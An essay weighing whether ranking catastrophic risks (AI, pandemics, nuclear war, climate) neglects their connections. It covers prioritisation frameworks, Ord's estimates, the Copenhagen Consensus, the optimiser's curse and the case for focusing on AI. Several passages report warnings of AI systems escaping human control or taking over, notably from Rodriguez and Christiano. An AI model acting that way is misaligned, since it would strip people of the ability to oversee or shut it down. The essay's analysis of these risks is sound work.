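# Whether ranking catastrophic risks neglects the connections between them

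## What it means to rank catastrophic risks, and what the critics object to

Ranking catastrophic risks means comparing dangers to humanity as a whole and deciding which should get the next share of money or work. Foundations, governments and researchers choosing a field all do this. Suppose a foundation has $100 million to spend on reducing the risks from advanced AI, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Its staff could spend it all on the most dangerous of the four, give each a quarter, or look for work that helps with several at once. Some critics think the staff had already made a mistake by listing the four dangers as separate items before choosing among these options.

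An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse of civilisation with no recovery. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a global scale, whether or not humanity could recover. Covid-19 was a global catastrophe but not an existential one. The choice of measure matters to the foundation because climate change looks far worse relative to the other three risks if the staff count all the harm of a hotter century than if they count only the chance that humanity never recovers.

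A cause area is a broad problem, such as pandemics or AI, that funders treat as one unit when they allocate money or careers. Marginal value is the good that the next unit of money or work would do, not the size of the whole problem. A risk factor is a condition that raises several catastrophic risks without being the final catastrophe. The standard example is great-power war, or war between the world's strongest states.

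### The arithmetic of a ranking

A common tool for the job is the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving created it, and 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers, developed a quantitative version with staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the good that an extra dollar does is the product of three ratios:

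(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

The percentages each appear once above and once below the division sign, so they cancel.

Importance, the first ratio, is the value of solving a given part of the problem. 80,000 Hours judges that value mainly by the effect on future generations, but people with other values can use a different measure.

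Tractability is the share of a problem that a given proportional increase in effort would solve. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* suggests that doubling the effort might remove 10 to 100 per cent of the damage from an easy problem, but perhaps 1 per cent from a slow one.

Neglectedness is the proportion by which one more dollar increases the existing budget, so it is higher when that budget is small. It is included because returns diminish as people tend to take the best opportunities first. It is the most disputed of the three factors. *Against neglectedness* objects that 80,000 Hours and the wider effective altruism movement, which tries to find how to do the most good with limited resources, give it too much weight with too little argument.

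Here is the calculation for the foundation's four candidates. All the numbers are invented, including the units of good.

| Problem | Current yearly spending | Good per 1% solved | % solved per 1% more resources | % increase from an extra $1 million | Good per extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $250 million | 100 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Engineered pandemics | $500 million | 30 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
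| Nuclear war | $200 million | 10 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Climate change | $100 billion | 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

AI ranks first of the four risks even though it is the hardest to make progress on. Climate change is the easiest, but it ranks last because so much money already goes into it.

80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking when one problem scores at least a hundred times higher than another, and considers anything under about thirty times a close call. By that rule, the staff can be reasonably confident only that climate change comes last in the table. AI scores twice as high as nuclear war, a difference well within the error of anyone's guesses.

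A ranking also doesn't determine how to divide the money, because the best split depends on how much a funder has to give. The marginal value of funding a problem falls as total spending on it rises, and if tractability stays constant, doubling the total halves the marginal value. On that assumption, a foundation with $100 million does best to give about $90 million to AI and $10 million to pandemics. A foundation with $1 billion should give about $420 million to AI, $510 million to pandemics and $70 million to nuclear war. AI is still ranked first but no longer gets the largest share, because it starts with $250 million in funding, compared with $500 million for pandemics, so its marginal value falls faster with each dollar added.

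The result also depends on how broadly the staff define each problem. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones (malaria looks more pressing than "global health") and that a motivated person could exploit this. Similarly, most of the climate change field has plenty of funders, but a narrow area within it, such as research on extreme warming, may not.

### Toby Ord's estimates

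In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord published well-known estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. He discussed them in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He put the chance at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI (roughly, AI systems whose goals conflict with humanity's), 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. His total over all sources was 1 in 6. Natural dangers add very little to that total, and he put the chance from asteroids and comets at about one in a million.

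Ord presented these estimates as his own judgements. The AI figure, for example, comes from multiplying two guesses. He thought it about 50 per cent likely that people would build something more intelligent than humanity this century, and 20 per cent likely that humanity would then lose control of its future.

Ord added that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, found even that margin surprisingly narrow. If the margin is right, AI and engineered pandemics could change places, since tripling the 1 in 30 estimate for pandemics brings it level with the 1 in 10 for AI. AI would still rank above nuclear war, because the lowest estimate for AI would be about eleven times the highest for nuclear war.

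MichaelA raised two further difficulties. First, the boundaries of "unaligned AI" are unclear, so Ord may or may not have meant to include AI that obeys a malicious owner or AI that destabilizes nuclear strategy. Second, the estimates cover the size of each risk but not its tractability or neglectedness, so they aren't enough on their own to set a budget.

The numbers are also dated. In *The Precipice Revisited* (February 2024), Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen, the risk from nuclear war had risen, and the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed. He gave no new figures and said that none of the old ones had changed much. In the interview *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), he still thought AI posed the most risk, especially this decade.

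A ranking of risks can change for reasons other than how dangerous they are. The 2024 update reported that the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45 per cent of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had pulled out. Even if the chance of nuclear war had stayed the same, the next dollar spent on preventing it would probably have become more valuable.

### Three claims that go by the name of prioritising

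People who defend "prioritising" may mean quite different things by it.

The mildest claim is that people can meaningfully compare how much a million dollars would do against different catastrophic risks. Anyone who divides a budget among those risks assumes something like this, even if they divide it equally.

A stronger claim is that the top-ranked risk should get most of the next resources. This follows from the ranking only if the gap between first and second place exceeds the error in the estimates and the budget is too small to use up the best opportunities. The billion-dollar foundation above accepts the ranking but gives less than half its money to the top risk.

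The strongest claim, exclusive focus, is that only the top risk counts and work on the others is close to worthless. The invented table doesn't support this for pandemics and nuclear war, where a dollar does three-quarters or half as much good as a dollar spent on AI. Nor does it show that existing work on climate change is worthless. The next dollar there does 400 times less good, but this is partly because others already spend $100 billion a year, and that spending may be doing a great deal of good. A low marginal value is a reason not to add money, not evidence that the current work has little value. Ord, who would like extra attention to go to more neglected risks than climate change, told Wiblin and colleagues that he was very glad so many people work on it.

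Exclusive focus also differs from working on one problem. A virologist who spends forty years on pandemics need not believe that nuclear disarmament is a waste of time. 80,000 Hours points out that an individual can work on only one or two problems at a time, while a large group acting together should most likely spread out over several. Ord made a similar argument about when advanced AI will arrive, in an interview that Wiblin recorded in July 2026. He thought it was fine for a person to plan around one date, as long as not everyone makes the same bet.

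### Two objections

Critics of ranking make two complaints that are easy to run together.

The neglect objection is that ranking leads people to neglect connected problems. If war makes an engineered pandemic more likely, or a race between states makes careless AI development more likely, then listing these problems separately leaves out part of each one's effect. For example, Ord guessed that removing the possibility of great-power war would remove about a tenth of all existential risk this century, or roughly a 1 in 60 chance of catastrophe. That is more than sixteen times his figure for nuclear war, yet great-power war isn't in his table because he counts it as a risk factor, and the table lists only final catastrophes.

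Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, divide the study of existential risk into three waves, which helps explain where this complaint comes from. The first wave grew out of transhumanism, the hope of using technology to move beyond present human limits. The second came with effective altruism and its concern for creating as much value as possible over the long term. Ord's table and the 80,000 Hours equation both belong to this wave. The third draws on disaster studies, environmental science and public policy, and looks at global systems more than at single threats. Beard and Torres stress that no wave has replaced another and that many scholars have moved between them.

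According to the self-defeat objection, people who treat one risk as the only legitimate concern weaken their own work on that risk, for instance by driving away allies whose help they need. Because this objection is about the effects of an attitude, it could be true even if that risk did matter more than all the others together.

Neither objection applies equally to all three claims. In its ordinary form, the neglect objection is that the present numbers are wrong, which is compatible with the mild claim that people can compare risks. 80,000 Hours accepts that an ideal measure of importance would include the benefits that progress on one problem brings to others. Ord likewise thought that one could compare a risk factor directly with a risk, by asking how much total risk would fall if the factor disappeared. Only a more radical version of the objection, in which the links are so dense that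 no single risk has a value of its own, would rule out comparison.

Whether the links between risks undermine the claim that the top risk should get most of the next resources depends on how large those links are. In the invented table, nuclear war would overtake AI if its effects on other risks slightly more than doubled its importance. Climate change would need a 400-fold increase. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that climate change might add between 0.1 and 1 percentage points of existential risk by straining governments and international relations, on top of the 0.1 points it poses directly. At the upper end, its total would be well above his figure for nuclear war but still only about a tenth of his figure for AI. He also said that researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk think climate change is a much bigger existential risk than he does, largely because of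 such indirect effects. The disagreement is about quantities, and Ord called his own estimates very rough guesses.

The neglect objection is easiest to support against an exclusive focus on one risk, because a single substantial link to another risk is enough. If war between great powers makes an AI catastrophe markedly more likely, then someone who cares only about AI risk has a reason to care about war.

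The self-defeat objection does not apply to comparing risks, because a funder can do that in a spreadsheet without offending anyone. It is only a weak objection to concentrating money on one risk, since the foundation can give $90 million of its $100 million to AI and remain on good terms with people who work on pandemics. It does apply to the view that other work is close to worthless, and especially to the habit of saying so.

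One objection can also apply without the other. Peace treaties do not change the path of an asteroid, so the neglect objection barely applies to the chance of an impact. But campaigners for asteroid defence who dismissed every other concern might still lose the support they needed.

People take four positions on these questions. Some would state openly which risks come first and by what criteria, and put most new effort into those risks. Others go further and would work on only one risk, because they think it is so large or so urgent that effort elsewhere hardly matters. A third group would treat the risks as one system and work on the links and shared causes through which failures spread or combine. A fourth would spread effort over several risks and several kinds of defence, since any ranking might be wrong.

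## The case for ranking risks openly and concentrating effort

People who want to rank risks openly argue that no foundation or government can do everything useful about every catastrophic risk, so some risks will get more of its next dollar than others whether or not anyone compares them. The Economist, reporting in 2004 on a ranking project it co-sponsored, noted that governments set priorities just by financing some things and not others, and that an observer could infer a ranking from their choices.

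If nobody has to defend a ranking of risks, money tends to follow last year's budget, the best-organised lobby or the most recent disaster. The Danish statistician Bjørn Lomborg, in *Global Crises, Global Solutions* (2005), argued that declining to prioritise only puts the decision "back in the shade". Speaking a few weeks after the Indian Ocean tsunami, he pointed out that the world was thinking about tsunamis while 800 million people were starving. He also thought agencies had a motive to avoid open rankings, since most of them would not come first.

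Some experts refuse to rank on principle. The economist Jeffrey Sachs chaired a World Health Organization commission that asked rich countries for more health aid. When asked what to do if the money fell short, the commission replied that choosing between programmes was ethically and politically beyond it, and hard to do sensibly, because the infrastructure for fighting AIDS would also help to fight measles. The charity evaluator GiveWell answered in *Denying the choice* (2009) that most donors can't fully fund even one programme, so they choose anyway. The commission was addressing governments, which could raise the total. Most funders of work on catastrophic risks are in the position GiveWell described.

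The case for concentrating effort also depends on the options differing a lot in value. Lomborg's project estimated that HIV prevention yields benefits of about forty times its cost, and he put the figure for general health clinics at perhaps two to one. At those ratios, $100 split equally between them does $2,100 worth of good, while $100 spent on HIV prevention alone does $4,000 worth. If the ratios were three to one and two to one, an even split would lose only a sixth of the possible good. Ord's estimate of the risk from unaligned AI is a hundred thousand times his estimate for asteroids and comets, which suggests that catastrophic risks differ enormously, but his figures are much less certain than those for HIV.

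This is why defenders want rankings stated openly. When Lomborg's experts compared their background papers, they found that the climate change paper used a far lower discount rate (the rate at which economists mark down future benefits) than the others. They could allow for the difference only because the assumption was written down.

### Why a small gift should go to one place

The economist Steven Landsburg went further in *Giving your all* (1997), arguing that small donors who care only about the recipients should give everything to a single charity.

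Suppose three charities already have budgets of x, y and z, and U(x, y, z) is the total good they do. A donor has an amount C to divide into gifts of Δx, Δy and Δz. If the gifts are small compared with the budgets, then

U(x + Δx, y + Δy, z + Δz) ≈ U(x, y, z) + (∂U/∂x)Δx + (∂U/∂y)Δy + (∂U/∂z)Δz

Each term in brackets is the marginal value of money at one charity. Because the gift is too small to change any of these values, moving a dollar from a charity with a lower marginal value to the one with the highest always increases the total. The donor therefore does the most good by giving all of C to that charity. Uncertainty about the charities doesn't change this, since U can stand for the good the donor expects on average.

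Landsburg also asked readers to imagine planning to give $100 to the aid agency CARE today and $100 to the American Cancer Society tomorrow, then hearing that a stranger has just given $100 to CARE. Hardly anyone would decide that CARE no longer needed their money. By the same reasoning, a donor's own first $100 to CARE is no reason to switch to the American Cancer Society.

In the invented table for the foundation with four risks, AI ranks above pandemics until it has received about $83 million in new money, so anyone with less than that should give it all to AI. GiveWell's Holden Karnofsky used a far lower threshold for real donors. He suggested in the comments on *Denying the choice* that a single gift was probably best for individuals giving under $250,000. Larger funders run into diminishing returns, and so can many small donors who follow the same ranking. Ten thousand people giving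 $10,000 each would move $100 million, so they would need someone to keep the ranking up to date.

The argument can hold even if the charities' problems are connected. U depends on all three budgets, so if money for preventing war also makes an AI catastrophe less likely, that benefit is part of the marginal value of preventing war. A donor can accept everything the critics say about connected risks and still give to only one charity, provided the estimates include the connections, which in practice they often don't.

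Felix Salmon, in *On giving to charity*, challenged a different premise, that the donor's total C is fixed. Some people may give more if they can support several causes they like. In the foundation's table, a donor who splits a gift evenly between AI and pandemics would need to give about 14 per cent more to do as much good as giving to AI alone, which seems possible. With ratios of forty to one and two to one, the donor would need to give 90 per cent more.

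### Ranking causes or ranking projects

Landsburg's argument applies to any list of options, but it matters what is on the list. Cause prioritisation compares whole problems, such as AI and pandemics. Within-cause prioritisation compares projects aimed at one problem, such as a vaccine platform and a ban on certain experiments. Cross-cause prioritisation compares projects regardless of which problem they address, so the vaccine platform is compared directly with a study of how AI systems fail.

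Comparing causes is quick and can reveal a neglected problem that people listing projects would have missed. But an important problem may have few good projects ready for funding, and a funder who drops a low-ranked cause also drops the best project in it. Specialists who compare projects within one cause have better data and more consistent measures, but they can spend years finding the best project in a field that shouldn't have been funded. Comparing projects across causes avoids both mistakes and counts all the benefits of a project that helps with several problems, such as pandemic prevention that also improves ordinary public health. It is also the hardest of the three methods, because the analyst must put very different benefits on one scale.

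Relying on one kind of prioritisation can misallocate effort even if every comparison is sound. A 2025 tally of ten organisations in or near the effective altruism movement counted the equivalent of about 198 full-time staff prioritising within single causes, 20 comparing causes and only 4 comparing projects across causes. This imbalance doesn't prove that effort is misallocated, because there are far more projects than causes to study and the tally counted general research on AI governance as prioritisation within a cause.

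### The Copenhagen Consensus of 2004

Lomborg's Copenhagen Consensus compared projects across causes. It dealt mainly with poverty and disease rather than human survival, but few open rankings of global problems have drawn as much argument.

The organisers chose ten challenges, including climate change, civil conflict, communicable diseases and malnutrition. For each one, a specialist wrote a paper proposing solutions and estimating their costs and benefits, and two others criticised it. In May 2004 a panel of eight economists, three of them Nobel laureates, questioned the authors over five days. The panel had to decide what the world should do first with an extra $50 billion. Each member ranked the proposals, and the panel ordered its list by the median of those rankings.

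The Copenhagen Consensus panel ranked control of HIV/AIDS first ($27 billion), followed by vitamins and minerals for malnourished people ($12 billion), free trade (at very low cost) and malaria control ($13 billion), according to the organisers' release *HIV/AIDS, Hunger, Free Trade and Malaria Top Experts' List* (2004). These sums total $52 billion. The panel ranked only 17 of the 38 proposals because it found too little information on the rest. It rated four as "bad": a guest-worker programme and all three climate proposals (two carbon taxes and the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut greenhouse gas emissions).

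Sachs, in *Seeking a global solution*, objected that $50 billion over five years was only about 0.03 per cent of rich countries' income, and that such a small budget favoured cheap, narrow projects. Lomborg answered that a funder with more money could go further down the same list. That works only if the order stays the same at every budget. According to the paper on communicable diseases, HIV and malaria programmes had to include stronger health services to succeed, but the panel ranked basic health services thirteenth, so a funder working down the list would pay for the programmes long before the services they depended on.

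A questioner at Lomborg's 2005 talk asked about the connections between problems, since climate change, for instance, might undo the gains from everything at the top of the list. Lomborg agreed that connections would matter if the project were redesigning all policy, but said it was only deciding how to spend an extra $50 billion. His answer addresses the fear that the world would drop everything else, but it doesn't show that the ranking was right, because connections also affect what the next dollar achieves.

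Civil conflict is the clearest example. The Economist noted that most other aid works badly in a country at war, so the benefits of reducing conflict would be much greater than the direct savings in lives. But the panel ranked none of the conflict proposals, for lack of evidence, so its list left out one of the problems with the most links to the others. This is a common weakness of judging projects one at a time.

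The climate result caused the most anger. Sachs pointed out that the main carbon tax in the background paper had benefits of about twice its cost, yet the panel called it bad. The discount rate explains much of the disagreement. Lomborg reported that climate action paid off at a low discount rate but that none of the proposals did at 3.5 per cent. The panel liked the idea of a carbon tax starting at about $2 a tonne and rising later, compared with about $150 in the background paper's version, but didn't rank it because nobody had worked it out in detail. It had ranked three expensive policies last, but many people thought it had ranked climate change itself last.

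Critics also complained about who was on the panel. Sachs wanted natural scientists and public health specialists. Lomborg replied that only economists are trained to weigh malaria against global warming. In *Copenhagen Consensus* (2004), the economist John Quiggin accused the organisers of stacking the panel against climate proposals. The Economist's correspondent, who sat in on the private sessions, rejected this. A parallel forum of students from 25 countries ranked climate change ninth out of ten, and Lomborg reported in *If we want winners, there will be losers* (2006) that eight UN ambassadors also gave it a low priority. These similar results are some evidence that the choice of panel members didn't decide the outcome, but weaker evidence that the outcome was right, since the students had heard the same presentations as the economists.

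The critics could make such specific objections because the organisers had published the question, the papers and the ranking. The organisers also revised the list in a second round in 2008, although the bottom hardly changed. Project Syndicate's *Doing Good Efficiently* (2008) reports that the panel rated HIV prevention lower in that round because of the progress since 2004.

### An expert ranking of 24 AI risks

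Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a more recent ranking of dangers within one cause area. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

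The experts considered 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons, but rated severity only for those they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Experts did this twice, first assuming that nobody adds new safeguards against AI risks, then assuming that governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective measures.

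These are the five risks with the highest average severity without new safeguards:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
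| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5 to 10% |

The top five differ by only 0.05 points in average severity, too little to justify concentrating on the first. The lowest of the 24 risks had a chance of catastrophe above 5 per cent, so the highest was little more than four times as likely. 80,000 Hours treats a gap of less than about thirty times between whole problems as a close call. Differences in tractability or neglectedness could still separate these risks, but Saeri and colleagues didn't ask how easily anyone could reduce them. They describe their ranking as one of perceived danger, not of costs and benefits. The fall in the last column might reflect tractability, or higher numbers might simply have further to fall.

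The risks also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could fall under dangerous capabilities or weapons. Competitive dynamics, meaning races that lead companies or states to release unsafe systems, are really a risk factor for several other items on the list.

In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to combine the probabilities. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe without new safeguards. If those 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 per cent. If the same events would set off all 18, it could be as low as 10 per cent. Saeri and colleagues didn't assess this joint probability, and they think the outcomes are likely to be correlated. A funder can't tell from the list whether reducing one risk would leave the overall chance of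 catastrophe almost unchanged or also reduce several other risks.

The survey offers some support for ranking risks by stated criteria. When all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, overreliance on AI came eighth, but it ranked twentieth by rated severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may be more salient to people who are not experts in them, though the worries may also reflect something the severity scale did not measure.

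The percentages are not reliable forecasts. Some of the experts volunteered, which may have selected for worried people, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

### The optimiser's curse

James Smith and Robert Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that even when estimates are unbiased, whoever picks the option with the highest estimate should expect its actual value to be lower than estimated.

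Suppose three projects would each do 10 units of good. The foundation's staff don't know this, and their estimates are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The estimates might be 9.2, 10.1 and 11.3. The staff choose the third project, expect 11.3 and get 10. If they did this many times, the highest estimate would average 10.85. With ten equally good projects, it would average about 11.5, because more estimates mean more chances for a large overestimate.

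The problem shrinks when the options really do differ. Smith and Winkler's correction to their paper (2007) gives results for three options with evenly spaced true values:

| Gap between neighbouring options, in standard deviations of the error | Chance that the top-ranked option is the best | Average overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
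| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

The remedy Smith and Winkler propose is to pull each estimate towards what similar projects usually achieve, and to pull harder when the estimate is less reliable. They call this "disciplined skepticism". With bell-shaped errors, the calculation is

adjusted estimate = usual value + w × (estimate − usual value)

where w is the variance of true values among similar projects, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error.

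For example, similar projects might do 2 units of good on average, with a standard deviation of 3, while a speculative project is estimated at 10 and a well-studied one at 7. If both estimates have an error of 3, the weight w on each estimate is 0.5. The estimates fall to 6 and 4.5, so the speculative project still ranks higher. But if the speculative project's error is 6 and the well-studied project's is only 1, their weights are 0.2 and 0.9. The adjusted estimates are then 3.6 and 6.5, so the well-studied project ranks higher.

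So the curse can change a ranking when some estimates are much less reliable than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* worried that this happens when people compare causes, since the value of AI safety research is far more uncertain than the short-term benefit of giving poor people cash. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, also treats the curse as a problem for anyone choosing the best cause. The adjustment is hard to make for existential risks because there are no past cases from which to estimate a usual value. Two careful people could start from different values and end up with different rankings.

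None of this is a reason to leave the ranking unstated, because someone who chooses by instinct is also picking the largest of several noisy impressions, and has no figures to adjust. The curse alone does not give a small donor a reason to split a gift either, since one option will normally still have the highest adjusted estimate. But it does undermine claims about how far ahead the top risk is. A hundredfold lead that comes from one speculative estimate may be mostly error, and a funder should discount it before deciding how much to concentrate its funding. The Copenhagen panel did this roughly, without a formula, by marking down the benefits of projects that corruption or bureaucracy might spoil.

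## The case for working on one risk only

Some people argue that AI is so important, or so imminent, that hardly anyone should work on anything else. Few people make that argument about pandemics or nuclear war today, so AI is the test case for focusing on only one risk.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can match skilled people in most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. The AI transition is the period in which such systems arrive and change the world.

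In *It's still up to us in 2027* (30 November 2026), the 80,000 Hours podcast host Luisa Rodriguez asked people working on other important problems to stop and move to AI safety. She told those who could switch to make a plan that week and apply for several jobs before Christmas. She thinks that within 12 to 18 months the world could reach a point of no return, after which nobody could control the most advanced models or switch them off.

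Rodriguez thinks other work has value. She described asking people to leave it as extremely painful, and said they could return to it if humanity survives. Her argument for exclusive focus is that there is a deadline, whereas each of the three usual arguments is that AI will make other work pointless.

### Three arguments that AI makes other work pointless

One argument is that aligned AI will solve the other problems. If people build a superintelligence that shares humanity's goals, it should be able to cure malaria, design defences against engineered viruses and find cheap substitutes for meat. A chemist who spends the next ten years searching for a malaria drug may then achieve only what the AI could have done in a week.

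Another argument is that misaligned AI will make the other problems irrelevant. If AI systems take control and kill everyone, it won't matter that people had almost eradicated malaria.

Together, these arguments seem to imply that the chemist's work would make no difference in any future. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes this "all or nothing" view as common among people who expect superintelligence, but rejects it.

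The remaining argument is that AI will change prices, laws, politics and perhaps people's values so much that today's plans will be obsolete. The argument applies even if the outcome is neither wonderful nor terrible. On this view, people working on other problems should save their money, keep their options open and make new plans once conditions are stable again.

These arguments apply only to benefits that arrive after the transition. In *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, ScienceMon (2025) drew the opposite conclusion from the same two extreme scenarios. ScienceMon, a biologist with no skills in AI safety, reasoned that by 2040 people would either be beyond help or hardly need it, and so wanted to give heavily to global health now. An insecticide-treated bednet lasts about three years, so it will have done most of its good before a transition five years away.

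A donor can account for AI by discounting benefits that take longer to arrive. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* (TAI is transformative AI) discusses an adjustment of this kind for global health charities. At a discount of 5 per cent a year, a benefit ten years away keeps about 60 per cent of its value, and one thirty years away about 21 per cent. The post points out that saving a life might become more valuable if AI goes well, because the person could live longer and better. For life-saving charities, it suggests discounting only for the chance of a catastrophe.

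### Testing the premises

To get from any of these arguments to exclusive focus on AI, someone needs three premises:

1. The AI transition will determine nearly all the value of the future, and work on other problems has little effect of its own.
2. If that is so, the only effective thing to do is to help the transition go well.
3. Only direct work on AI, such as alignment research, helps it go well.

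The claim that the transition will determine nearly everything is most plausible if the transition is a single, sudden event, but it may be many changes spread over decades. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would be able to do 90 per cent of office and other knowledge jobs by 2034. He gave about even odds that it would then take at least another ten years for AI to be doing half of those jobs. On that schedule, a project to improve hospitals in a poor country could be useful for many years.

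*What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), a conference talk from July 2026, similarly argued that no milestone a company reaches in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. The speaker acknowledged that a future discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself, could undermine his forecast. Both forecasts came before the jump in AI mathematics in October 2026, which persuaded some people that such a discontinuity was near.

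People have been wrong about bottlenecks before. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1951 that, barring something unforeseeable, the century would end with human life extinct, civilisation in ruins or a world government holding all the major weapons. None of these happened, and ordinary diplomacy and conventional arms continued to matter. This is some reason to doubt similar predictions about AI, though one failed forecast is weak evidence about a different technology.

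The chance of a takeover by misaligned AI also does not remove much of the value of other work unless it is very high. If that chance is 10 per cent, the chemist's work still counts in the other 90 per cent of futures. A 50 per cent chance only halves the work's expected value. The chance would have to be 99 per cent to make the work a hundred times less valuable.

The prospect of aligned AI can remove more, but only from problems that more intelligence would solve. Effective HIV treatments already exist, yet political decisions in the United States took away money and infrastructure that delivered them. AI might invent cheap cultured meat, but companies would still have to build the factories, and many customers might refuse to eat it. Meat producers would also use AI to make factory farming more profitable. No comparable industry profits from malaria, so aligned AI is more likely to solve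 malaria than to solve factory farming.

Here is an invented example that puts the possibilities together. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that misaligned AI ends everything, a 50 per cent chance that aligned AI does nine-tenths of what a project would have achieved, and a 20 per cent chance that AI changes little for decades. The project's long-term value is then multiplied by

0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.25

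The project loses three-quarters of its value, which might be enough to change a funder's mind, but it is still far from worthless.

Waiting until the effects of AI are clearer also has problems. A field that stops work loses its specialists, so nobody may be left to make the new plans. And if people have no idea whether AI will help or hinder a project, the two possibilities may roughly cancel out, leaving the present plan as good a bet as before.

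Even if the future depends on the transition, people may not know how to improve it. The unpredictability that makes plans for hospitals obsolete could make plans for AI obsolete too. Worries about AI risk have also led some people to found and fund AI companies, which may have brought the danger closer. And if AI will soon do malaria research better than people can, it may soon do alignment research better too. A defender can reply that somebody has to check the AI systems before trusting them with that job. That is a good reason to do some kinds of AI work now, but it doesn't justify everything called AI safety.

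The premise that only direct AI work helps is the weakest of the three. Governments that have learned to track diseases together might find it easier to cooperate in an AI emergency. AI can also make work on another risk more valuable. Lack of knowledge is currently the main obstacle to making a biological weapon, so restricting the sale of ingredients reduces the risk only somewhat. If AI supplies the knowledge, those restrictions become much more important.

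Defenders could count all such work as "AI work", but then their conclusion would no longer require many people to change jobs. If they keep the definition narrow, the conclusion is striking, but they have to show that disease surveillance and control of ingredients do almost nothing for the transition. Their critics have mostly shown that such work would help, but have not shown that it would help as much as direct work on AI.

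### Useless or merely outweighed

These objections don't affect the simplest argument for choosing AI, which is that the same effort would do far more good there than on other projects. AI can outweigh a project in this way even if the project is valuable. The argument that AI undercuts a project is different because it concerns the value of the project itself, which would fall if AI solved the problem, made it moot or upset the plan.

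Suppose a year's work on hospitals does 10 units of good, and a year's work on AI safety does 1,000. Someone argues that AI will eliminate three-quarters of the value of the hospital work, leaving 2.5 units. Even if the hospital worker refutes this completely, the figure only returns to 10, and AI safety still does a hundred times as much good.

This is the best reply to the objections above, and I expect many people who choose AI hold this view rather than the more extreme one. It also corrects a natural bias. People who have spent years on a problem are likely to ask whether AI has made their work useless, and to be relieved when it hasn't. The harder question is whether they could now do much more good by switching. The most valuable projects are probably different if AGI is five years away rather than fifty.

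But the claim that AI outweighs everything else is itself a ranking. Its defenders still have to estimate what particular AI projects achieve. The optimiser's curse and diminishing returns apply here as they do to any other ranking.

Money for AI safety is arriving quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reported that Resolution, a new AI safety organisation with close to 30 staff, had raised $160 million from Coefficient Giving. *Open Thread 451* reported that Coefficient Giving was also offering founders of AI safety groups up to $20 million to build an organisation, and more in exceptional cases. The same post told small donors that large funders had covered most of the obvious opportunities, and suggested giving to political candidates and partisan groups that can't accept some kinds of institutional money.

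Rodriguez likewise said that a lot of money was available for good projects, while many organisations couldn't find the right people. If so, the case for moving to AI is stronger for a skilled worker than for a donor with a few thousand dollars. Even if it makes sense to focus a career exclusively on AI, it might not make sense to restrict donations in the same way.

### The grounds for urgency

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method that made modern chatbots possible, gave the most prominent recent warning. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. He told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). By this he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals, decide what happens on Earth, and be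 as hard for any person to stop as the US military would be.

Christiano said that the warning was not based on a quantitative model and that any number would be someone's subjective opinion. He thought the chance of a takeover would be roughly even if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped the real chance was much lower because they would not go that fast, but he still considered it exceptionally high under realistic government policies. He saw meaningful risk even in the next six to 12 months, although much of the risk would come later.

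In September he had given figures of 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). He described those as personal judgements too.

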